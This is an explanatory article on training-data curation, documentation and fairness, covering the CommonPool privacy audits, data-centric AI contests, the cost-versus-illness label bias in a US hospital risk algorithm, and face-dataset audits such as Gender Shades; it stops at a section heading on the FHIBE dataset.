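# Dataset Design, Documentation and Governance in AI Safety and Ethics

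## What training data is and what data-centric AI means

Training data is the set of examples from which a machine-learning model learns. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules that the computer follows. To train a model, a developer instead supplies examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until its outputs fit the examples. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. Gaps and errors in the examples tend to reappear in the model's behaviour.

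Training datasets have long been too large for people to read. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, learned from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and books, and its makers assumed that the text was good. Today's models usually draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. Held's Stanford lecture slides, *Data, Data, and Data*, put it at about 100 trillion tokens and describe most of it as garbage or worse. It therefore needs curation, which means deciding what goes into a dataset, in what proportions, and what is removed. Filtering is the part of curation that removes items by rule or with a classifier, a small model that sorts items into classes. Annotation attaches labels to items, by hand or by software. The target label is what a model learns to predict, and it may only be a proxy for what the model's users care about.

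### One dataset from purpose to withdrawal

*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes dataset development as a cycle, like software development, in which later discoveries lead the makers to revisit earlier choices. CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions, is a good dataset to follow through that cycle because its makers described each step and outsiders later checked the result.

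*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced CommonPool for research on how to choose training data for models that link pictures to words. It defined a better choice as one that gives the trained model a higher average score on 38 tests of image recognition and retrieval. This definition affects people because pictures of anyone the tests do not cover can be removed from a dataset without lowering the score.

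The team took image addresses and captions from Common Crawl's snapshots of 2014 to 2022. They found about 88 billion candidate pairs, tried to download some 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion. They treated everything publicly reachable as available, which was risky because they did not ask the people in the images, who may never have known that somebody had put their pictures online. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, searched the resulting dataset and found credit card and passport numbers. They estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés.

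Software then removed pairs with threatening or obscene captions or sexually explicit images, about 19 per cent of the total. At this scale, a team must decide how much error to accept from a classifier whose outputs nobody will review. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, still found large quantities of images from sexually explicit websites in the filtered data.

The most important annotation for privacy was a set of boxes around faces, which let the download script blur them. Gadre's team used a free detector that caught 90.5 per cent of faces in their own comparison, against 93.8 per cent for a commercial product from Amazon. In their privacy audit, Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring misses at least 100 million images of real faces in a collection of billions of images. Anyone who wants to extract faces can also use the boxes to find them.

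The curators warned in the documentation that sensitive data was "highly likely" to be present. They chose not to measure it, so later users learned that a risk existed but not that the data included hundreds of thousands of résumés. Such gaps are common. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that public documentation is most complete on what a dataset is for and least complete on how its makers collected and processed it.

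Gadre and colleagues released DataComp as a table of captions and image addresses, which a script uses to download the images. They intended it only for academic research, but its licence, CC-BY-4.0, permits commercial use. Users can also turn off the face blurring. The datasets had 2.2 million downloads when the privacy auditors wrote. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so nobody outside the companies can say whether a commercial model was trained on the DataComp datasets.

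Maintenance means correcting a dataset after release, which requires deciding who has to find the errors. Hugging Face, the platform that hosts CommonPool, links to a tool that lets people search for their own data and have it removed. This leaves the search to the people least likely to know it is needed, since someone whose passport is in the collection would have to suspect it was there before looking.

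Finally, a curator can withdraw a dataset. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, record the removal of TinyImages, an image collection in which auditors had found harmful pictures. The effect of a withdrawal depends on what the curators planned beforehand. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, the text counterpart of DataComp, promised to announce any withdrawal on their website. Only users who check the website will see such an announcement, and it does not delete copies already downloaded or undo the training of models that have already learned from the data.

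### Which data goes into which stage of training

Developers train a language model in stages, using different data at each stage. One example is a relatively small model, with 7 billion parameters, that Li and colleagues built to test their dataset.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it uses general text. Li's team used 2.5 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web pages, with computer code and mathematics added. Midtraining is a short late part of pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality text. The team call theirs a cool-down. For the last 200 billion tokens in one run and the last 270 billion in another, they switched to a mixture of 70 per cent web text, filtered more strictly, and 30 per cent mathematics. They then averaged the two resulting models.

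A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using data such as requests paired with good answers, or people's choices between two answers. These datasets are far smaller than those used for pretraining. Held lists LIMA, which has 1,000 hand-picked examples, and Alpaca, which has 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Developers do it during post-training, and outsiders do it too, as when a law firm fine-tunes a model on its own contracts. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer has no control over the data that others use to fine-tune it.

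### Changing the data or changing the model

Data-centric AI means improving a system by changing its data while keeping the training procedure fixed. A model-centred method keeps the data fixed and changes the architecture (the layout of the model's calculations), the training procedure or the outputs. Raschka gives this definition in the book *Machine Learning Q and AI* and explains that one side stays fixed because a team that changes both at once cannot tell which change helped. In a working project, Raschka would alternate between the two.

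*Data-Centric AI vs Model-Centric AI*, a set of MIT lecture slides, counts systematic techniques as data-centric AI, such as using an algorithm to select the most informative subset of a dataset. It excludes merely doubling a dataset's size and hand-picking a few examples that look useful.

The standard illustration comes from an October 2021 talk, *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (Ng, 2021). Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who founded the company Landing AI, described a steel plant that wanted software to spot 39 kinds of defect in photographs of steel sheets. The system had reached 76 per cent accuracy and the plant needed 90. Several teams spent months trying other model architectures and training settings without improving accuracy. An engineer from Landing AI then kept the model and examined the labels. One defect, specks of lubricant, appeared in about 30 of some 10,000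 images, and two annotators had been drawing the boxes around it in different ways. Both ways were reasonable, but mixing them gave the model contradictory examples, so the engineer had the annotators agree on one convention. After about two weeks of such work on the data, accuracy passed 90 per cent.

Ng, who tells this story, heads a company that sells tools for this job, and he does not say how much of the gain came from the boxes. Thirty images can hardly account for all of it. He also sketches a better argument for consistent labels, from learning theory. Suppose a model must learn which scratches make a pill defective. If every annotator rejects scratches longer than 2.5 millimetres and accepts the rest, the labels follow a fixed rule, and the model's error on new pills can shrink in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples. If annotators disagree at random,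 the error may shrink only in proportion to 1/√*m*. Leaving constants aside, reaching an error of one in a hundred then takes 100 consistently labelled examples or 10,000 inconsistently labelled ones. That difference decides whether the project is possible for a factory with fifty photographs of a defect, whereas a company with a hundred million images can often let the noise average out.

### From a campaign to a contest

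Ng launched the idea of data-centric AI in a talk on 24 March 2021 and in a letter to readers, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*. In the letter, Ng described an AI system as code plus data and observed that researchers had spent decades improving the code while holding the data fixed. Ng also objected to the common joke that 80 per cent of machine learning is data cleaning, "as though that were a lesser task". Ng expected work on data to bring faster progress in many applications, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples, which is a narrower claim than the slogan that grew out of it.

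A later competition reversed the usual rules by fixing the model and having contestants improve the data, a flawed set of handwritten Roman numerals. They could change only the images and labels, within a cap on the dataset's size. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy rose from 64.4 per cent to 85.8 per cent, compared with 90.2 per cent for people. Automated methods for selecting images and generating variants of them did better than finding and repairing wrong labels, the approach the organisers had expected to win. This result does not fit well with the steel plant example.

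DataPerf, a suite of five contests under MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and academics, grew out of that experience. Its debugging contest shows how work on data can be measured. Contestants receive a set of images, some with wrong labels, and submit a program that ranks the images by how much harm each is likely to do to the model. The organisers' server corrects the labels in that order and retrains the model after every correction. The score is the share of images it must correct before the model reaches 95 per cent of the accuracy that a fully clean dataset would give. That share is about 52 per cent when images are corrected in random order and under 16 per cent with a method called DataScope.

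DataComp, the project behind CommonPool, applied the same principle to web-scale data. Contestants choose a subset of the pool, and standard code uses it to train a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions. The contest has four sizes, requiring from 4 to about 40,000 hours on a single graphics processor, so that small laboratories can take part. Within each size, the total number of training examples is fixed, so a model trained on a smaller subset sees each example more times and needs the same amount of computation.

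The organisers' best entry combined two filters. The first used an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption matched its picture, and kept the top 30 per cent. The second kept pictures that resembled those in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that is the field's standard test. 1.4 billion of the 12.8 billion pairs passed both filters, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 72.3 to 79.2 per cent. Some of that gain came from selecting data to suit the test, since the second filter compared pictures with ImageNet's own training set. The average over all 38 tests rose less, from 62.1 to 66.3. Random subsets of the pool brought no gain, so the improvement came from which pairs the filters kept.

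Li and colleagues repeated the exercise for text, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens, and judged the quality of data by how well models trained on it scored on 53 tests. A simple classifier beat more elaborate filters, but its success depended on the texts it was given as examples of good writing. A language model trained on the filtered text scored 35.7 on the main scale when the examples came from Wikipedia. It scored 41.0 when they were answers written for AI assistants and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms.

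### Higher accuracy and less harm

Ng's examples are all about improving accuracy, but the term "data-centric AI" also covers changing training data to reduce harm. Such changes can affect safety and fairness outcomes. A safety outcome is whether people get hurt by what a system does or helps someone do, as when a chatbot explains how to make a poison or repeats a private address from its training text. A fairness outcome is whether a system's mistakes and benefits fall evenly on different groups. A speech recogniser that mishears one accent far more often than another is unfair even if its average accuracy is excellent.

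A change to the data can serve both aims. Blurring the faces in CommonPool protected at least some people and reduced the trained models' accuracy only slightly. The caption-matching filter serves the two aims less well. Hong and colleagues reran it on 12.8 million pairs from the pool and compared the data before and after filtering. The filter removed captions containing words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" at higher rates than captions with other identity words, and it also removed material from non-Western websites at higher rates. Among pictures of a single face, those that software classed as male outnumbered those it classed as female by 42.1 per cent before filtering and by 63.9 per cent afterwards. The shares of the two groups that the filter kept differed by only 3.8 percentage points, but it keeps only about three pairs in ten, so a small difference shifts the balance considerably.

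These figures depend on software that guesses who is in a picture, and such software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Part of the gap may also arise because some websites have better captions. The researchers audited the dataset, not a model trained on it, so harm to users remains a plausible inference. Gadre and colleagues did test models, and saw a similar conflict when they added outside datasets to the pool. One combination raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points, but the outside data could also make the models more likely to misclassify people's faces.

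Neither contest's rankings would reflect this conflict. Gadre's team ran two fairness tasks but did not count them among the 38 tests that make up the score, and Li and colleagues suggest that others could extend their benchmark to cover fairness and safety. A contestant can therefore rise in either ranking with a dataset that serves some people worse than the one it replaced.

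## A hospital algorithm trained to predict cost instead of illness

A dataset can cover the right people, with accurate records, and still lead to unfair decisions because a developer chose the wrong target label. The best-known case is a commercial tool that US health systems used to pick patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their primary care doctor. Places are scarce and expensive, so health systems rank patients with software. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

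Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, worked with a large academic hospital and obtained data that outsiders rarely see: the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input, and less money is spent on caring for Black patients than for equally sick white patients.

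### Why cost is a biased measure of need

Health systems want to know which patients the programme would help most. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it, so they assume that the sickest patients benefit most and look for those. Hospital databases don't record future need, but insurance claims record what each patient's care cost. The developer therefore trained the tool on one year's claims (age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs) to predict total medical spending the following year.

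Predicting cost was a normal choice. Sick people do cost more to treat, and the programmes exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But cost depends on how much care people get as well as how ill they are.

Carol and Denise, two invented patients, have the same four conditions at the same severity: diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and asthma. Both are insured. Carol has paid sick leave and lives near a clinic. She sees a kidney specialist and has every test her doctor orders, so her care costs about $3,000 a year per condition, or $12,000 in total. Denise loses a day's wages whenever she sees a doctor and has to take two buses to get there. She skips the specialist and some of the tests, so her care costs $2,000 a year per condition, or $8,000 in total.

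A model trained on thousands of past patients will predict about $12,000 for a claims history like Carol's and $8,000 for one like Denise's. If the programme admits patients predicted to cost $12,000 or more, Carol gets a nurse but Denise does not. Denise would need six conditions to qualify, whereas Carol needed four. Next year's bills will probably confirm both predictions, because Denise will still lose wages when she sees a doctor. A developer who checks the predictions against the bills will conclude that the model works.

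If Black patients are in Denise's position more often than white patients, the tool will put them at a disadvantage even though it has no information about race. Obermeyer and colleagues give two kinds of reasons why this happens. Poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, even for people with insurance. Race also affects treatment directly, through doctors' perceptions of Black patients and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

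### What the hospital's records showed

The sample consisted of insured patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether a given risk score corresponded to the same average health in Black and white patients. An unbiased tool would satisfy E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, white], where *R* is the risk score, *H* is a measure of health in the following year and E denotes the average. They mainly measured health by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8.

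Laboratory results showed the same pattern. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. The researchers used earlier studies to calculate that the gap in blood pressure implied a 7.6 per cent difference in mortality, and the gap in blood sugar a 30 per cent difference.

The tool passed the same test when the outcome was cost instead of health. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. The results for cost and health differ because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Comparing averages alone would have hidden this gap, since Black patients in the sample were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540). Their care also involved less surgery and fewer specialists, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

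To measure how the health gap affected selection, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance, so 46.5 per cent shows the size of the disparity and is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

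### What a different target label achieved

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in the target label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. None used race. The researchers kept a third of the data out of training, and the table describes the patients in that third whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

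| Target label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group and found more illness. The group accounted for less of the total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending. Care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, and it increases some other costs, such as primary care, so a health system that wants to save money would lose little by predicting illness. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) considers total cost a reasonable label for a developer who wants to reduce total cost, and recommends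 a health measure where need matters most.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company kept the inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. This test used past records, so it does not show that more Black patients got a nurse or that anyone's health improved.

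The paper does not name the product. *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (KFF Health News, 2019) identifies the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019, the day the paper was published. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that the tool, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model predicted cost well, which was true but did not answer the criticism. In a 2019 news report archived in the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were supposed to combine the score with other information, above all a doctor's judgement.

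The hospital's enrolment records suggest that doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias, although administrative rules also affected who could enrol. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the researchers could not distinguish the difference from chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9 per cent.

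The researchers hoped the manufacturer would use a better label in a future version of the product. The public reports don't make clear whether it did.

### Why more data would not have helped

More records would not correct the model's prediction for patients like Denise, because cost understates their need every time. Ng's point that a company with enough examples can let noisy labels average out applies to random errors, which cancel because some are too high and others too low. With more records, the model's prediction for Denise gets closer to $8,000, the average cost of patients with her history, rather than to her need.

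Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have helped either. More data helps when a model makes more mistakes on groups that are rare in its training data, as some face recognition systems do. This tool already predicted Black patients' costs accurately, and even a perfect model of cost would rank Carol above Denise.

More information about each patient can make the problem worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, compare a simple model, which predicts cost from some of the available inputs, with a complex one that uses additional inputs. Suppose the simple model uses a patient's current health and the complex one adds past spending. Let *G* be the amount by which the addition reduces the mean squared error in predicting cost. Let *K* be the average covariance between the complex model's prediction and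 actual need among patients with the same current health, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. With cost and need on the same scale, their theorem gives:

change in mean squared error in predicting need = *G* − 2*K*

The complex model is better at predicting need only if *K* is more than half of *G*. If past spending reflects only access to care, *K* is zero, and every improvement in predicting cost makes the prediction of need worse by the same amount.

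They tested this on artificial patient records that Obermeyer's team had modelled on the real ones and released. Both models predicted cost. The complex one used 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the simple one used only the 128 that described current health. For every programme size, the simple model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. A hospital that can only train a model to predict cost could therefore improve its selection by giving the model fewer inputs, although the size of the gain with real patients is uncertain.

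Another remedy is to remove race from the inputs, which many medical specialties have done, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). This could not have fixed the hospital algorithm, which never used race. Including race can help when the records are worse for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024) examines a risk score affected by under-reported family histories. Black participants made up 74.4 per cent of the higher-risk half when the score took account of race, and 66.1 per cent when it did not. The race-adjusted score was also better calibrated.

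### The objection that every label is a proxy

A count of chronic conditions is also biased, because doctors can only diagnose patients they see, so people who get less care have fewer illnesses on record. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. Its scores underestimated the risk of having diabetes in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls measurement bias inevitable.

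If this objection holds for the hospital tool and Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in health is wider than 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Training a model on recorded conditions would then be a weaker remedy, because the model would still miss some of the people who need help.

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) accept that their health measures are also biased, but argue that the bias is far smaller than in cost and that an organisation should compare its tool's scores with several measures. When they replaced the count of conditions with laboratory values such as blood sugar and cholesterol, Black patients were still sicker on most measures and at most score levels. This is good evidence that differences in how doctors diagnose did not produce the result, but it cannot rule out an error that all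 the measures share. They do share one, because even a laboratory value exists only for a patient who came in for a test.

One of their partner organisations found a way to reduce that error when identifying people with poorly controlled diabetes. A model would normally treat patients without a blood sugar test as if their blood sugar were low. The organisation instead trained its model only on patients who had taken the test, used it to score everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients at highest risk. In early results, these were disproportionately patients of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods. The kits would supply the missing labels, which choosing a different column from the existing data could not do.

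The patients with the greatest need may also not be the ones who benefit most from care. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that decision-makers usually want to predict a counterfactual, meaning what would happen under a different decision. For care management, they would need to predict the difference the programme would make to a patient's health. Someone with six advanced illnesses might gain less from a nurse's help than someone with two early ones. Obermeyer's team knew this but kept the industry's assumption that the sickest gain most. Their new label tracks illness more closely but doesn't test that assumption. A health system could test it by randomly allocating some places among similar patients.

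### Label choice in other health tools

The *Playbook* reports that in its authors' work, wrong targets were far more common than unrepresentative data, though that work covered only organisations that chose to collaborate. One example is the Emergency Severity Index, which nearly every US emergency department uses to decide who needs attention first. It relies partly on how many resources a patient will probably use, which varies with race and insurance. At one large medical centre, the index was much better at detecting critical conditions in white patients than in Black patients.

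The *Playbook* also warns that no basic automated check can reveal a wrong target, because a person has to decide what the tool should predict. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) introduces AEquity, a method that automates part of the work by comparing how well a model can learn a given label for different groups. With 1,024 patient records, AEquity flagged cost as a biased label, and the difference between Black and white patients in the high-risk group disappeared when chronic conditions were the label. People still had to supply the candidate labels, the same three that Obermeyer's team had tried in 2019.

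Hospitals often buy these tools from outside vendors, so someone has to ask what a product predicts before patients can benefit from a better label. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, urges health system leaders to audit tools before deploying them, and provides a checklist and sample contract clauses to help. Hospitals are becoming more responsible for this work as the federal government narrows its own requirements. Finding out the target label can take some effort. In an example from the *Playbook*, the manager in charge of a tool says it predicts "risk", and only the developer's promotional material states that it predicts the next year's costs.

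## Face datasets: who is in them and who agreed

Software that analyses faces is the usual example of a system trained on too few people from some groups. Adding photographs of people from those groups should help, whereas more records would not have made the hospital algorithm fairer, because its target label was wrong. But developers have mostly taken photographs from the web without asking the people in them.

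### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, one each from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer vision company. The products guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. This is a different task from face recognition, which identifies the person.

The two researchers, then at MIT and Microsoft, first examined the benchmarks, the sets of test photographs that developers use to measure accuracy. They classified skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6 per cent of the people had lighter skin and 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women, so a product could misclassify all of these women and still score 95 per cent.

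They therefore built a more balanced benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and most of their people have skin towards the light or dark end of the scale. The table gives each product's error rates on the new benchmark.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
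|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the benchmark but accounted for at least 61 per cent of each product's errors. A buyer who saw only the last column might have thought all three products were good enough to use.

Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether worse photographs could have produced the pattern, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Skin colour itself may still not be the cause. They suggest that darker skin may be associated with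 face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the training data. They could not check this because none of the companies described its training data.

All three companies had released new versions of their products by August 2018, when Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for their paper *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2 per cent for Microsoft, 4 per cent for Face++ and 17 per cent for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent. This suggests that being named in public pushed the three companies to act. The benchmark had not changed, so most of the original gap must have been avoidable. How much of the improvement came from data is less clear, because Microsoft said it had both expanded its training data and improved its classifier.

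### When more images close a gap

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to work out whether more data would help. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, and taking a majority vote of the models on each face. A group's error then has three parts:

- Noise (*N*) is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available, for example because a photograph is too dark.
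- Bias (*B*) is the error that arises when the majority vote differs from the best possible prediction, usually because the model is too simple to fit that group. This statistical meaning is narrower than the everyday one.
- Variance (*V*) is the error that arises when single models stray from the majority vote, usually because they have seen too few examples.

For groups 0 and 1, the gap in error is:

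gap = |(*N*₀ − *N*₁) + (*B*₀ − *B*₁) + (*V*₀ − *V*₁)|

When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the noise and variance terms need weights, because a model that differs from a wrong majority prediction is right. More examples of a group reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new information about each person reduces noise.

Chen and colleagues also found that a group's error usually falls along a predictable curve, α/*n*^β + δ, as its number of training examples, *n*, grows. The constants α and β set how high the error starts and how fast it falls. The floor, δ, consists of the noise and whatever bias remains with unlimited data.

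Suppose a face classifier's error for each group is 0.02 + 3/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training images of that group. A group with 10,000 images has an error of 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. A group with 500 images has an error of 0.02 + 0.134 = 0.154, about three times as high. Adding 1,500 images of the smaller group would lower its error to 0.087, and a total of 10,000 would lower it to 0.05, the same as the larger group's.

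Suppose the smaller group's photographs are so dark that annotators often guess at the labels, in both the training and test images. No model can predict these guesses, so the lowest possible error for this group rises to 0.10. With 10,000 images its error is still 0.13, and adding more can't bring it below 0.10. Random mistakes in training labels can average out, as Ng pointed out, but a correct answer still counts as an error when the test label is wrong. The developer should spend the money on better lighting and new labels.

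On real data, Chen and colleagues found one gap in error between women and men that more data might close and another that it might only narrow. When they predicted readers' ratings of books from their reviews, the error was larger for books by women, but the fitted curves suggested that enough extra reviews of books by the less represented gender could close the gap. They also predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000. The model missed high earners more often among women than among men. This gap shrank by 40 per cent when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, but the curves suggested that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

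A group's share of the data does not always predict how accurate a model will be for that group. In a third test, the researchers used a model to predict from clinical notes which intensive care patients would die. White patients made up 70.8 per cent of the sample, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4 per cent.

In practice, nobody can observe the error floor. A developer can estimate variance by retraining a model on different samples, but *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that noise and bias are defined relative to the best possible classifier, which is usually unknown. Extrapolating a learning curve is therefore a reasonable way to decide whether to buy another thousand images, but it is unreliable for predicting what a million would achieve.

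A developer could instead leave the data unchanged and require the model to make equal errors across groups. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between groups, this means giving at least one group worse predictions than the best available. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) found that existing fairness methods for image classifiers narrowed gaps by making results worse for every group, and most of all for the group that had done best.

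### The dispute over whether bias is a data problem

In June 2020 Twitter users tried out PULSE, a Duke University program that generates a sharp face to match a blurred one. Given a blurred photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said the underlying model had learned from a dataset of mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru, by then at Google, replied that biased datasets do not account for all the harms of machine learning, and that many scholars had already explained why. LeCun then listed other causes, including the model's architecture, its objective and how people deploy it. The argument grew bitter, and LeCun announced he was leaving Twitter.

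*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper, finds that researchers in such discussions often talk past one another. It separates where a bias arises from who is responsible for it. LeCun's first remark was a plausible account of where one program's bias arose. Gebru was objecting to an account of harm that covered only that question. A correct account of the training data does not excuse whoever chose that dataset or whoever decides whether to release a program that works badly for Black people.

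*Biased Programmers?* (2020) reports a field experiment in which about 400 engineers built programs to predict people's performance in mathematics. The experimenters varied the engineers' training data, incentives and awareness of bias, and found that biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions.

Biased data can produce a model biased in the opposite direction, as *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows with an economic model. If a loan officer dislikes lending to women and approves only those who make an exceptionally good impression, which the files do not record, the women who get loans will repay more reliably than men whose files look the same. A model trained on these loans then rates women as safer borrowers, and the more prejudiced the officer was, the more it favours them. The result depends on repayment being known only for people the officer approved, and on the officer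 using information that is missing from the model's data.

Models can also amplify bias in the data. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) uses the term "algorithmic bias" for bias that the model adds or amplifies. If two-thirds of the people cooking in the training pictures are women, a model will be right most often about cooks whose faces are unclear by always predicting "woman", which makes its predictions more lopsided than the pictures.

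Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued for looking at model design in a 2021 article, *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*. To make a trained network small enough to run on a phone, developers often delete the connections that contribute least. Overall accuracy hardly changes, but errors can rise sharply on rare kinds of example, because the network had been using some of its spare capacity to memorize them. The training data does not change, so the decision to shrink the network determines who bears the extra errors. Hooker makes similar arguments about training time and about adding random noise to protect privacy.

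In Chen and colleagues' terms, Hooker argues that design choices change a group's bias and variance even when the data stays fixed. The harm is greatest for groups with few examples, so balancing the dataset would reduce it. But developers can only balance a dataset by recorded characteristics, and Hooker says recording all the relevant ones is often impractical. A design that works well on rare examples could protect people whose group nobody labeled.

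### A million faces from Flickr

In January 2019 IBM released a dataset called Diversity in Faces, partly in response to Buolamwini's research. It contained nearly a million photographs annotated with people's skin tone and facial geometry. According to *IBM Diversity in Faces*, a page on Exposing.ai, IBM wanted to correct the bias in face datasets whose subjects were overwhelmingly light-skinned and male.

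The photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses* recounts that in March 2019 Olivia Solon of NBC News told some of the photographers that their pictures were in the dataset, and found them "surprised and disconcerted". IBM offered to remove pictures if photographers emailed links to them, but it had not published a list of the pictures it had used. Solon called removal almost impossible. One of the photographers led a class action against IBM.

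HealthBlawg's *IBM’s Facial Recognition Database* (2019) criticised NBC's headline for calling the photographs "scraped", because the photographers had published them under Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work without paying for it. IBM also said it was using the dataset for research and not commercially. This is a fair defence on copyright, but the licence comes from the photographer. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) noted that the people in the pictures had not consented.

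### FHIBE, a dataset built on consent

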